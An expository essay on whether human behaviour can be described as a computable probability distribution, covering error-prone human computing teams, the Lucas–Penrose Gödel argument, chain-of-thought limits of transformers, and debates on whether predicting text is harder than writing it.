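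The clerks have to vote on each step. If they work through all ten thousand steps separately and compare only their final answers, each has a 1 in 22,000 chance of being right, so there will almost never be a correct majority. Counting the votes can also go wrong, so it is safer for every clerk to look at all three sheets and correct her own than to rely on one supervisor, whose slip would affect everyone.

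Reliability improves quickly as the group grows. With five clerks, a majority vote fails only if at least three are wrong, which has a probability of about 10*p*³. If each clerk makes one mistake per thousand steps, the group would have a 99 per cent chance of completing a million steps correctly. The argument that people can execute any algorithm assumed a person who follows rules reliably. A large enough group of unreliable people can come as close to that reliability as needed, provided that their mistakes are independent.

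### Mistakes that people share

Different people's errors usually aren't independent. Blanch found that calculating every number two or three times was not enough. Grier explains that this was because people using the same technique on the same calculation are likely to make the same mistakes. Many slips are mix-ups like those of Crichton's participants, and a confusing step can mislead three people in the same way. They may also all be using a worksheet with the same misprint.

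Even a few shared mistakes undo most of the benefit of voting. Suppose each clerk still makes one mistake per thousand steps, but all three make one in ten of these mistakes together. The majority is then wrong about once in ten thousand steps. The chance of completing ten thousand steps correctly drops from 97 per cent to about 36 per cent, and adding more clerks would barely help.

Blanch solved this by having the numbers checked with a different calculation. Her clerks subtracted each entry in a table from the next, then did the same with the differences, and so on. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49 have differences of 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, which go up by 2 every time. If someone has written 17 instead of 16, the second differences are 2, 3, 0, 3 and 2, and the irregularity shows where to look for the error. Most smooth functions behave much like a polynomial over a short stretch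 of a table, so the method works for logarithms too. It does not catch a wrong formula, which can produce a smooth table of wrong numbers.

The project therefore used other checks. Roegel says the project compared most of its logarithms with a separate base-10 table by adding the entries in groups of ten and converting the totals. It found no errors in either table. *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a historical note by the US National Security Agency, says that few if any errors were ever found in the project's published tables. The clerks must have made many more on their worksheets. The accuracy came from worksheets, repeated work and independent checks together, and no individual clerk could have matched it.

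### What people could do and what they do

Shirriff stopped after two of the 128 rounds, although he could have done the rest the same way. Most people would stop sooner. A clerk with a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving up at each step has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of reaching the ten-thousandth, even if she never makes a mistake. Another clerk can take over if the first has left everything on paper, as Turing's clerk does in her note, but somebody has to want the calculation finished.

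People who stay at their desks may not follow the instructions either. Panko distinguishes honest mistakes from violations, in which someone knowingly departs from the required practice. A bored clerk might skip a check or guess a digit. She might also copy her neighbour's answer, so two of the three votes would come from a single calculation.

Pay and morale affect how often this happens. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who broke factory jobs down into prescribed movements, used higher wages to get workers to follow his procedures, but they still hated the work. Morale seems to have been better at the Mathematical Tables Project. Rankin's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* quotes the mathematician Ida Rhodes, who spent much of her day looking after ill or disabled colleagues. Rhodes remembered people who had despised themselves becoming a team with "a magnificent esprit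 de corps".

During the Second World War, Blanch removed units and physical descriptions from secret calculations so that the clerks could not guess what they were working on. A person who understands the work may notice that a pressure change of 145 hectopascals is absurd, while a clerk who knew only the rules would pass it on. She may also see that a long row of multiplications ends in "times zero" and write 0 without doing them, which gives the correct answer but does not execute the algorithm.

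If a thousand people had the rules of SHA-256, a pencil and a free afternoon, nearly all could probably learn to compute one round. Some would compute several, some would lose their place and continue anyway, and some would make up digits that looked random. Many would look for a computer or give up.

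## What it means for human behaviour to be a computable distribution

If a thousand people spent an afternoon computing SHA-256 by hand, nobody could predict exactly which digits a particular person would write down. Each possible sequence of digits still has some probability, and an algorithm might be able to calculate it. Whether one could depends on how precise the probability has to be, how long people have to work, and who they are.

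### The definition

Let *x* be a context, meaning all the information available to a person, written as a string of symbols. Let *y* be a possible response, also a string. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that someone from a specified population responds to *x* with *y*. This distribution is computable if one algorithm can take any *x*, any *y* and any whole number *k*, and return a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of P(*y* | *x*). *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) applies the same standard to a single computable number.

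Suppose the probability of "cup" after "She poured the coffee into the" is 0.6. For *k* = 10, the algorithm may return any fraction within 1/1,024 of 0.6, such as 0.5995. For *k* = 20, the fraction must be within about a millionth of 0.6.

Even close approximations may not show whether two probabilities are exactly equal. If "cup" and "mug" are equally likely, the algorithm can compute both probabilities to a billion decimal places without proving it, because they might differ in the next place. For the same reason, it may never prove that a response has a probability of exactly zero.

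Ackerman and colleagues also describe a distribution as computable if a Turing machine with a supply of random bits can sample from it to any accuracy. To sample the word after "the", the machine uses its random bits as the digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. It outputs "cup" if the fraction is below 0.6, "mug" if it is between 0.6 and 0.85, and so on. If the sampler is certain to finish, one can also estimate the probabilities by running it on every sequence of, say, 30 random bits and counting how many lead to "cup", but that takes more than a billion runs.

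### Why a table is enough

Such an algorithm exists if contexts and responses have a maximum length. With 100 different characters, contexts of up to 10,000 characters and responses of up to 1,000, there are about 10²²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, most of them gibberish. *Identification of Probabilities of Languages* (2012) puts the number of elements in all the languages that have ever existed below 10¹⁰⁰. Both numbers are finite, so a finite table could have a row for every combination.

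If the population is a thousand people who each respond once, every probability is a whole number of thousandths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all fractions are computable numbers, so the algorithm only has to look up each probability in a table. Nobody could fill in the table, but the definition requires only that the algorithm exists.

A probability might instead be a tendency in people that no head count captures exactly. It could then be a number that no machine can compute. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, allow that uncomputable true probabilities may exist, although no machine could learn them. A single uncomputable probability in the table would make the distribution uncomputable, because the algorithm has to approximate every probability to any precision.

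But even if ten billion people each answered the same question once a second for a century, and their answers were independent, we could estimate the probability of each answer only to within about one in ten billion. A table of these probabilities rounded to twenty decimal places would be a computable distribution that no such experiment could distinguish from the real one.

The table argument therefore succeeds because it assumes very little. It works equally well for the weather or for niplav's tulip, and does not depend on whether people can execute algorithms.

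### Short, fast and possible to find

A much stronger claim is that a short algorithm gives the probabilities. A table of people's answers to "What is *a* times *b*?" for forty-digit numbers would need about 10⁸⁰ rows, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. But if the people are careful and have paper, a page of instructions for long multiplication gives nearly all the entries correctly, and a few more pages about common slips might cover most of the rest. Because people can execute the algorithm, a description of it can replace all those rows.

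A short algorithm can still be slow. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of sentences that state the two prime factors of a number. A program can write "The prime factors of 22,499 are 149 × 151" by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A program that has to continue from "The prime factors of 22,499 are" must factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer when the primes have hundreds of digits. The continuation is still computable, because trying every possible divisor eventually works. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about long strings generated from a short random seed. A program can easily expand the seed into the whole string, but someone who sees only the beginning of the string may be unable to continue it.

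Finding the algorithm from data is a further problem. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) describes a learner that almost surely settles on the right distribution eventually, if the distribution belongs to a set whose members an algorithm can list. No such list contains every computable distribution, so even if human behaviour is computable, this learner may not find its distribution.

### A clerk who never stops

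Once time is unlimited, the definition excludes some behaviour. Suppose a clerk has unlimited paper and never dies, tires or makes a mistake. Each prompt describes a program, which she runs step by step, writing down its answer if it stops.

What she has written by any particular step is computable. An algorithm can find out what is on her paper after a million steps by running the same program for a million steps.

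The probability that she ever answers is not computable. It is 1 if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an algorithm could return this probability to within a quarter. A result above a half would mean that the program stops, and a result below a half that it runs for ever. The algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it stops. No algorithm can do this, for much the same reason that Turing's tester cannot exist. Both 0 and 1 are trivial to compute, but no single algorithm gives the right one for every program. This is why the definition asks for one algorithm that covers all contexts.

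An algorithm can still approach the probability from below. It runs the program alongside the clerk and estimates 0 until the program stops and 1 afterwards. The estimate never falls and is eventually right, but nobody can tell in general whether a 0 is final. Ackerman and colleagues call functions of this kind lower semicomputable. If someone chooses the clerk's program by flipping a coin for each of its bits, the probability that she ever answers is a single number between 0 and 1, which an algorithm can also approach from below. The lower bound rises as more of the possible programs stop, but no algorithm can calculate how far it remains below the true probability. If the programs are written in a suitable code, this probability is Chaitin's constant, which Kim and Kang give as an example of a number that no machine can compute.

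This result requires the clerk never to give up. If she has a small, constant chance of giving up at each step, her behaviour is computable even with no time limit. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000. After 6,930 steps, the chance that she is still working is below 1 in 1,024 (2⁻¹⁰), whatever the program. An algorithm that runs the program for 6,930 steps can therefore give the probability that she ever answers to within 2⁻¹⁰. Each further binary digit of precision takes about 693 more steps.

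A similar problem arises with language models, which produce text one piece at a time until they produce an end marker. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) points out that some sets of next-word probabilities leave a chance that the text never ends. The probabilities of all finished texts then add up to less than 1. The text is certain to end, with probability 1, if the end marker has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance at every step.

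A person can carry out only a limited number of steps, even over a whole career of calculating, and an algorithm can run any program for that many steps and check whether it has stopped. So a person's ability to execute any algorithm does not make her behaviour over a fixed time uncomputable, although predicting it may take a lot of computation.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers and physicists deny that human thought is computable. The philosopher John Lucas published the best-known argument for this view in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classes the argument as an objection about mappings from inputs to outputs, so if it succeeds, it applies to what people say and write as well as to what they experience.

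Lucas's argument relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem applies to any formal system, meaning a set of exact rules for proving statements, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that such a system cannot prove. Roughly, the statement is "this statement has no proof in the system". *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas's claim that a machine must be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". Lucas argued that there is therefore a statement of this kind that the machine cannot prove, but that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. He concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

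But Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove this too. To assert the statement itself, a person has to know that the system is consistent. If the system captures all her mathematical judgements, she has to know that she never contradicts herself. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), a core objection to Lucas and Penrose is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Even *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything* (2024), which favours their side, grants that human thought is either non-algorithmic or inconsistent.

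*Non-computability of Human Intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue. An experimenter gives a man the description of a machine and tells him that it computes everything he will ever print. The man believes he is sound, so he reasons that if the machine matches him, it is also sound and its Gödel statement is true. When the experimenter asks whether he will print the statement, he has to say no, because he does not know that the machine matches him.

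Savelyev then offers a different argument, which avoids Gödel's theorem and assumes only that the person is sound in a limited respect. It concludes that at least some person, placed in a certain set-up, is not computable if they are sound in this respect. He also accepts that, for any experimenter and any limited time, there may be a machine that passes as human. The argument is therefore compatible with a computable distribution for everything people do within a time limit.

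*Provability of Consistency* (2026) raises a different objection to Lucas and Penrose. It argues that formal arithmetic can verify its own consistency if "consistency" means what Hilbert originally wanted. This would remove the limitation that Lucas and Penrose attribute to machines. But the argument depends on a disputable choice of definition, and the objection about soundness works without it.

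### A question about infinite memory

Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, considers a Turing machine that is asked "Is your memory infinite?" If it checks its tape square by square, it will never finish. A program that prints "yes" without checking would also print "yes" on a machine with a finite tape, where that answer is false. Muraleedharan concludes that the machine cannot know the answer, but the mathematician who defined the machine can.

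The mathematician knows the answer because she put it in the definition. A program given the definition could also read the answer from it. If she could see only a few squares at a time, she could not tell an endless tape from a very long one either.

Muraleedharan also proposes that a human could help sort programs by guessing how much memory each one needs. He treats the guess as a random choice among all whole numbers, each equally likely, so that it exceeds any requirement with probability 1. But no distribution gives every whole number the same probability, since the probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity. Any actual guesser would exceed some number less than once in a million tries, and many programs need more memory than that number.

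### Whether physics is computable

The brain might still do something uncomputable for physical reasons. Savelyev is right that laws can be deterministic without being computable. For example, a lamp that flashed in the *n*th second if and only if the *n*th program eventually halts would follow a definite rule that no algorithm could apply. Laws that fix only probabilities can also be uncomputable.

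Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, describes the usual view among physicists that a powerful enough computer could calculate in advance anything we can measure. He calls this the physical Church-Turing thesis. He says that nobody has proposed an experiment on a closed system with fully specified starting conditions whose result would be impossible in principle to calculate beforehand. This is good evidence for the thesis but not proof, and Wolpert himself does not assume it.

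Penrose thinks the brain is an exception and that explaining it will take new physics. With Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, play a central part in the mind. Max Tegmark calculated that such quantum states typically break down too quickly to affect how the brain works. Muraleedharan replies that this calculation does not completely rule out quantum effects. Even if Penrose is right, the rounded table would match people's behaviour, as long as their responses have a maximum length.

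### Language and conversation

Human languages allow infinitely many sentences, but a short program can also generate infinitely many. Some linguists have proposed grammars that need a more powerful machine than Granger's nested-stack machines, but a Turing machine can list every sentence that a finite set of exact rules generates. Anyone who claims that language is beyond a Turing machine must therefore be talking about something other than these rules, such as how people choose what to say.

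Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, assume that a computable process generates all the language a child hears. They call this a mild restriction because cognitive science takes the computability of mental processes as a founding assumption. That explains why their colleagues accept the restriction, but it is not evidence that it is true. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that the positive results in related work by Chater and Vitányi hold partly because that work leaves out data from uncomputable processes. The objection is fair for endless streams of language, which these results concern, but it does not apply to any finite collection of sentences, since some program can always print the collection.

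The definition of the human distribution covers conversation because *x* includes everything that anyone has said so far, so interaction just makes the context longer. Conversation still seems less like a Turing machine's work because new input keeps arriving. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope*, list seven features that Turing's model leaves out, including interaction, several processes running at once, real time and reflection on one's own processing. They argue that models of the mind need these features to describe what people do, but that none of them changes which functions are computable.

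### Chance

The distribution of people's choices can be computable even if those choices involve real chance, for instance because random events in nerve cells tip some decisions. An algorithm can calculate that a fair coin has a probability of ½ of landing heads, and that any particular sequence of 100 flips has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, without predicting any of the flips. Similarly, a predictor that gives "cup" a probability of 0.6 is exactly right when 400 people in a thousand write something else.

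Hsu and colleagues describe the source of language as a Turing machine combined with a stream of coin flips. Only the structure has to be computable, not the coin flips. Wolpert also handles chance by giving a machine an extra tape of random bits.

Muraleedharan also claims that repeated quantum measurements can compute sequences that no Turing machine can, and the distinction between outcomes and probabilities answers this claim too. An endless record of fair coin flips would almost certainly be uncomputable, because there are far more endless sequences than programs. But nobody could use the coin to get a particular uncomputable sequence, and the distribution of the flips is easy to compute.

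Basing a choice on a coin flip would make the distribution of behaviour uncomputable only if the coin's probability of heads were an uncomputable number. A machine could then imitate the coin exactly only by flipping the coin itself. Without the coin, the machine could still approximate it, using a probability estimated to about three decimal places from a million earlier flips.

### Which humans

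"The human distribution" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans. Before electronic computers, when a computer was a person who did calculations, people would probably have continued "The computer took off her" with "coat". Today many readers would suspect a misprint. The answers to "4,738 × 6,295 =" depend on whether the people are eight-year-olds, Gertrude Blanch's clerks or students with phones. They also depend on how long people have and whether they are allowed to write things down, so *x* has to include these conditions as well as the words.

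A distribution that describes a mixed population also has to cover whole transcripts, with a person's first answer forming part of the context for her second. Suppose half the people in a group are British and always finish "He put the shopping in the" with "boot", and the other half are American and always write "trunk". Each word then has a probability of 0.5. An imitator that draws each answer independently will use both words in half of all pairs of answers, which no one in the group would do. A distribution over whole transcripts can still be computable. Hsu and colleagues let sentences depend on one another in any computable way, and even let the language change partway through.

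When a written prompt has some chance of occurring, the conditional probability that "cup" comes next equals the probability of the prompt followed by "cup", divided by the probability of the prompt. An algorithm that can compute the probabilities of whole texts can do this division. But a context can also include a physical quantity, such as the exact temperature of the room, with infinitely many digits. Such a context has probability zero, so the division is undefined.

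Ackerman and colleagues constructed two quantities whose joint distribution is computable, although no algorithm can compute the distribution of one given the exact value of the other, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) gives a simpler example. As the first quantity approaches a certain value, the second is spread evenly between some fraction and 1, and the fraction rises towards an uncomputable limit. Only finitely many of the fractions matter at any given precision, so the joint distribution is computable. At the value itself, the second quantity is spread evenly between the uncomputable limit and 1, so its conditional distribution is uncomputable. This should not affect real people, because every thermometer and sense organ makes errors. Ackerman and colleagues proved that conditional distributions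 become computable if the measurement includes independent random error of a smooth enough kind.

Contexts that nobody has met are harder to deal with. Kim and Kang prove that a machine can learn the true probability of a sentence over a finite, idealised collection of natural language. Because the collection is finite, an algorithm can do this by counting. But for any prompt outside the collection, counting gives zero divided by zero. Kim and Kang also leave open whether a true probability exists in the world.

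The human distribution concerns what people *would* do, so it is supposed to cover new prompts too. Almost no pair of forty-digit numbers has ever appeared in a multiplication problem, but there is little doubt what careful people with paper would answer, because they would execute a known algorithm. It is much less clear how people would continue a letter about a family quarrel on Mars in 2300. The answer might depend on what they had read that morning, or on whether "people" means readers now or the settlers' neighbours. Two predictors could match every existing record and still give different predictions for the letter. We could settle that case for a thousand people by asking them, but there are far more possible prompts than anyone could ask about.

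## Predicting a person who is running an algorithm

A predictor that knows which algorithm a careful clerk is following, and what is on her paper at the start, can predict what she will write by carrying out the same steps. A computer can do this far faster than she can, but it still has to carry out every step unless there is a method that reaches her answer in fewer steps.

### Shortcuts

Some algorithms have shortcuts. Someone adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 does 9,999 additions, but a predictor can get the total, 50,005,000, by multiplying 10,000 by 10,001 and halving the result. Rule 90, a table of the same kind as Rule 110, makes a cell 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. A person following it would write out 1,024 rows to find a cell's value after 1,024 rounds. A predictor only has to check the two cells in the first row that are 1,024 places to the left and right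 of that cell, because the cell will be 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110.

No shortcut works for every algorithm. Suppose a forecasting program could take any other program, its input and a number *t*, and report in far fewer than *t* steps whether that program will answer 1 within *t* steps. Anyone could then write a contrary program that takes a program's code, uses the forecaster to predict what that program does when given that same code as input, and answers 0 if the prediction is that it will answer 1, and 1 otherwise. When the contrary program is given its own code, it finishes within *t* steps because the forecaster is fast, and its answer is the opposite of the forecast. So a forecaster that is always right can't be that fast. This is the same argument as the one against Turing's tester, with a time limit added.

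Complexity theorists prove a more general result in the same way. *Lecture 5*, from a University of Washington course, gives the time hierarchy theorem. If *r* log *r* grows more slowly than *t*, a Turing machine can solve some problems in about *t* steps that no Turing machine can solve in about *r*. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps on inputs of length *n*, but not in about *n*² by any method. For an input of 1,000 symbols, that is a billion steps against a million, ignoring constant factors. A general method for predicting *t* steps of work with only *r* steps would solve these problems too quickly, so it can't exist.

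The theorem guarantees that some programs have no shortcut, but not that the programs people use are among them. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 has no shortcut, for instance. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to predict it is to go through its steps, and he suspects that human behaviour is irreducible. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) propose a formal definition and prove that nothing can compute the *n*th state of such a process faster than a simulation does. Their definition makes Wolfram's suspicion more precise, but they don't show that human behaviour meets it.

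In *Computational irreducibility and notions of simulation for Turing machines*, Krumm and Müller imagine a cook in a deterministic world. Researchers scan him and his flat one evening, and a computer in a locked safe works out which breakfast he will make. Krumm and Müller conjecture that a universal machine can reproduce the outputs of most other machines only by simulating them step by step in some form. If so, the computer would have to represent every state the cook goes through between the scan and breakfast. They are still looking for a rigorous version of the conjecture that might be true.

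Mistakes can reduce the computation needed to predict a real clerk. A clerk who makes one mistake per thousand operations has about a 1 in 16 billion chance of getting through the 23,500 operations of a Bitcoin hash correctly, so a predictor gains almost nothing by computing the right hash. If three clerks vote on every step and err independently, they will reach the right hash 93 per cent of the time, so it becomes worth computing.

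### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every token (a word or word fragment) takes in information from the tokens before it. The last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. A longer text requires more arithmetic in each layer but no more layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) therefore treats one pass through the model as a circuit of fixed depth.

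This limits the number of steps that can follow one another, not the total amount of work. Multiplying two forty-digit numbers takes a person 1,600 single-digit multiplications, but none of them depends on another, so a circuit can do them all at once. Multiplication is in TC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth in which the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits can include gates that output whether most of their inputs are 1.

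Problems are harder for such a circuit when each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of shuffles, each chosen from the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce (the group A₅). A person with paper can find the final order by writing down the new order after each shuffle.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a symbolic version of this problem, with lists of 8 to 128 shuffles. Models that learned to write the running result after each shuffle answered correctly at every length. When the researchers erased these notes before the models answered, accuracy fell to one in 60, the same as guessing. Models trained without notes did well only on short lists, though models with more layers could handle longer ones. Without their notes, larger models that anyone can download also did no better than guessing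 when given the same problem in words.

The paper proves that no training method can make any transformer without its notes more accurate than the best shallow circuit. For the shuffling problem, He and colleagues put that limit at chance once the list is long enough. Their result must depend on an unproven assumption for transformers whose numerical precision grows with the length of the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, though most experts strongly doubt it does.

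### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought consists of the notes a model writes before it answers. Each token becomes part of the model's input for the next pass, so a model that writes a thousand tokens can do a thousand passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens, plus the tokens needed to write out the result.

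Each token records one step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction moved. For the machine that adds 1 to 1011, the model would write three tokens. The first two each mean "wrote 0, moved left, still carrying", and the third means "wrote 1, stopped". The model never stores the tape itself. To find the symbol the machine is scanning, the model adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's position, then reads what the machine wrote the last time it was there. If the machine has never been there, the model looks at the original input. Turing's clerk, who leaves herself a note after every step, works in much the same way.

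How much a transformer can do depends on how many tokens it may write. For inputs of length *n*, Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey and Merrill and Sabharwal's paper give these results:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² steps |
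| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

Some of these proofs use simplified transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's model can attend to a single earlier token and ignore all the others, whereas real models use softmax, a formula that always gives every earlier token some weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with softmax can also run any Turing machine. But *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) calculates that this construction needs exponentially many tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction needs only about as many tokens as the machine takes steps, and it works with the rounded numbers that real models use, but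 the model has to get slightly larger as the time limit increases.

None of this shows that training will produce such a model. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search method on sudokus. Models that regularly replaced their notes with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their notes failed once the notes became too long. The theory also shows that a deep enough transformer can do the shuffling problem without notes, by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes nine rounds for 512 shuffles. The downloadable models that He and colleagues tested don't seem to have learned this method.

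On the mathematics problem sets MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. These results are harder to interpret because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on the problems, and a model trained to rely on notes may do worse without them than a model trained to answer directly.

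Some tasks also need a minimum number of notes. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) establishes such minimums for a weaker type of transformer, in which each part of a layer looks at only one earlier token. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), multiplying, finding a median and telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s each require such a transformer to write a chain at least proportional to the length of the input. Since multiplication is in TC⁰, the minimum for a real transformer could be much lower.

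A model predicting a person's text has only the words she has already written. If she showed her working, each line is usually a short step from the last, and a single pass may be enough. If she wrote only the question and the answer, the model has to do her whole calculation in the few passes it uses to predict the answer. It could write its own working first, but models don't normally do this in the first and longest part of their training.

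### Predictors and authors

In his 2023 post about the models behind ChatGPT, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting text is harder than being the person who wrote it. One of his examples is a web page that shows a hash followed by the text that produced it. The page's author chose the text, computed its hash and put the hash first. A predictor that has read only the hash has to find the text by trial and error, since nobody knows a shortcut.

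If the text is eight random letters, there are about 209 billion candidates. Checking them all takes under two minutes at two billion hashes per second, roughly the speed of the mining chip that Shirriff describes. Checking every candidate for twenty random letters would take about 300 billion years, but the author would need hardly any more time to compute the hash than for eight.

Predicting what someone writes can take far more computation than repeating her steps. A predictor that knows the author's starting point can follow her forwards. But as someone pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky, texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it, so a predictor has to work out the cause from the effect. Similarly, if a text lists large numbers followed by their prime factors, the predictor has to factor each number, while the author may have started with the primes and multiplied them.

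Yudkowsky also gave more ordinary examples. Models have to predict the results in scientific papers, which nobody could have known before the experiment. They also have to predict, word by word at a fixed rate, paragraphs that took their authors days to write. Predicting a person's mistake requires working out in advance which mistake she will make, something she doesn't have to do herself. Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' task is harder than being a human, and concluded that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way people do.

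The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the two tasks are not comparable. Part of what brains do is predict sensory input. Doing this perfectly would require understanding more or less everything in the observable universe, which is just as hard as predicting all text perfectly. No system does either task perfectly, so a comparison has to specify how well each must be done. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, predicted text better than humans could but did not match them at what humans do. Kulveit noted that a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and he can't, but that this doesn't make the phone more intelligent. He thought it more useful to ask what each system does with its limited data and computing power.

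Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering a narrower claim. Some people had argued that a system trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it, because it would never need abilities they lack. He argued that better prediction can require such abilities, so the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Kulveit agreed with this conclusion but not with parts of the argument.

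Another commenter objected that near-perfect prediction is unattainable, so it doesn't matter what a perfect predictor would need. The commenter saw nothing to suggest that a transformer of any realistic size, trained on any realistic amount of text, could ever reverse a hash. This is a good objection to any forecast based on perfect prediction. It does not refute the narrower claim, because a model could predict the results of experiments much better than people can without being able to reverse a hash.

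In the first reply to the post, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, accepted that models are best thought of as predictors. (A copy of the post on another site names him as the reply's author.) He added that the training objective doesn't determine where a model's most useful thinking comes from. Suppose one model predicts how a news story will end, and another predicts the words of a person reasoning about the ending step by step. If the second gives better answers, some of its ability comes from copying useful human steps. One possible reason, suggested by the results on chains of thought, is that a model that writes out the reasoning can do more steps in sequence than one that answers at once.

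### What the average loss rewards

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, the loss for that word is −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is zero for a word given probability 1, one bit for a probability of one half, and about 20 bits for a probability of one in a million.

Suppose one word in a million is the output of a calculation that the model can't do, and that the model's loss on each such word is 20 bits higher than a perfect predictor's. This raises the average loss by 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002 bits per word. The model would reduce its average loss by slightly more if it raised the probability of the correct word from 0.60 to 0.61 in one place per thousand words. Each such change lowers the loss on that word by log₂(0.61/0.60), or 0.024 bits, which averages 0.000024 bits per word. Training therefore hardly rewards the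 model for learning the calculation.

Hashes are also hard to learn through training, which changes a model in small steps that each have to improve its predictions a little. A model learning to multiply can get the last digit right before the others, but working out half the rounds of SHA-256 does not improve its predictions of the output.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared this to a version of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in a code that nobody can break. Perfect play would require breaking the code, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A player who guesses still wins a third of the time, and the difficulty of perfect play doesn't measure how clever she is.

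Average loss rises much more when a model can't do calculations that are common and can be learned gradually. If one word in a thousand depends on such a calculation, and failing to do it adds five bits to the loss on that word, the average loss rises by 0.005 bits per word, 250 times as much as for the rare outputs. Short sums, chess moves and the next line of a proof are much closer to this case than to hashes. So the average-loss argument explains why models won't learn to reverse hashes, but it doesn't imply that their abilities are limited to the human level.

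### Doing the opposite

The contrary program defeats a forecaster by running it and giving the opposite answer. A person could try the same. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that this makes people unpredictable in principle, even if their behaviour follows exact laws. He imagined a predictor who has all the relevant facts and laws and keeps the prediction secret. The person being predicted has the same information and ability to calculate, and wants to prove the predictor wrong. She works out what he must have predicted and does something else.

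David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the predictor and the person can't both have enough time. The predictor has to work out the result of the person's calculation, so the time he needs depends on how long she calculates. She has to repeat his calculation, so the time she needs depends on how long he calculates. A predictor could have enough time for any given person, and vice versa, but Scriven had assumed that both could have enough at once.

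Suppose a predictor stops after a million steps. A person needs at least 1,000,001 steps to repeat its calculation and then do the opposite of what it predicts. If she has that many, the prediction fails, but a predictor with two million steps could follow everything she does and predict her choice correctly. With three million steps, she could make that prediction fail too. People are therefore predictable in principle, but not by a predictor whose whole calculation they can repeat before they have to act.

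She can prove the predictor wrong without any calculation if he has to announce his prediction first. If he tells her that she will turn left, she turns right, however long he has worked on it. He can still write the correct prediction on a hidden piece of paper, because his announcement is then part of the context for that prediction. Sometimes he can also announce a correct probability. If she turns left with probability 1 − *q* whenever he announces that she will turn left with probability *q*, he will be right if he says one half.

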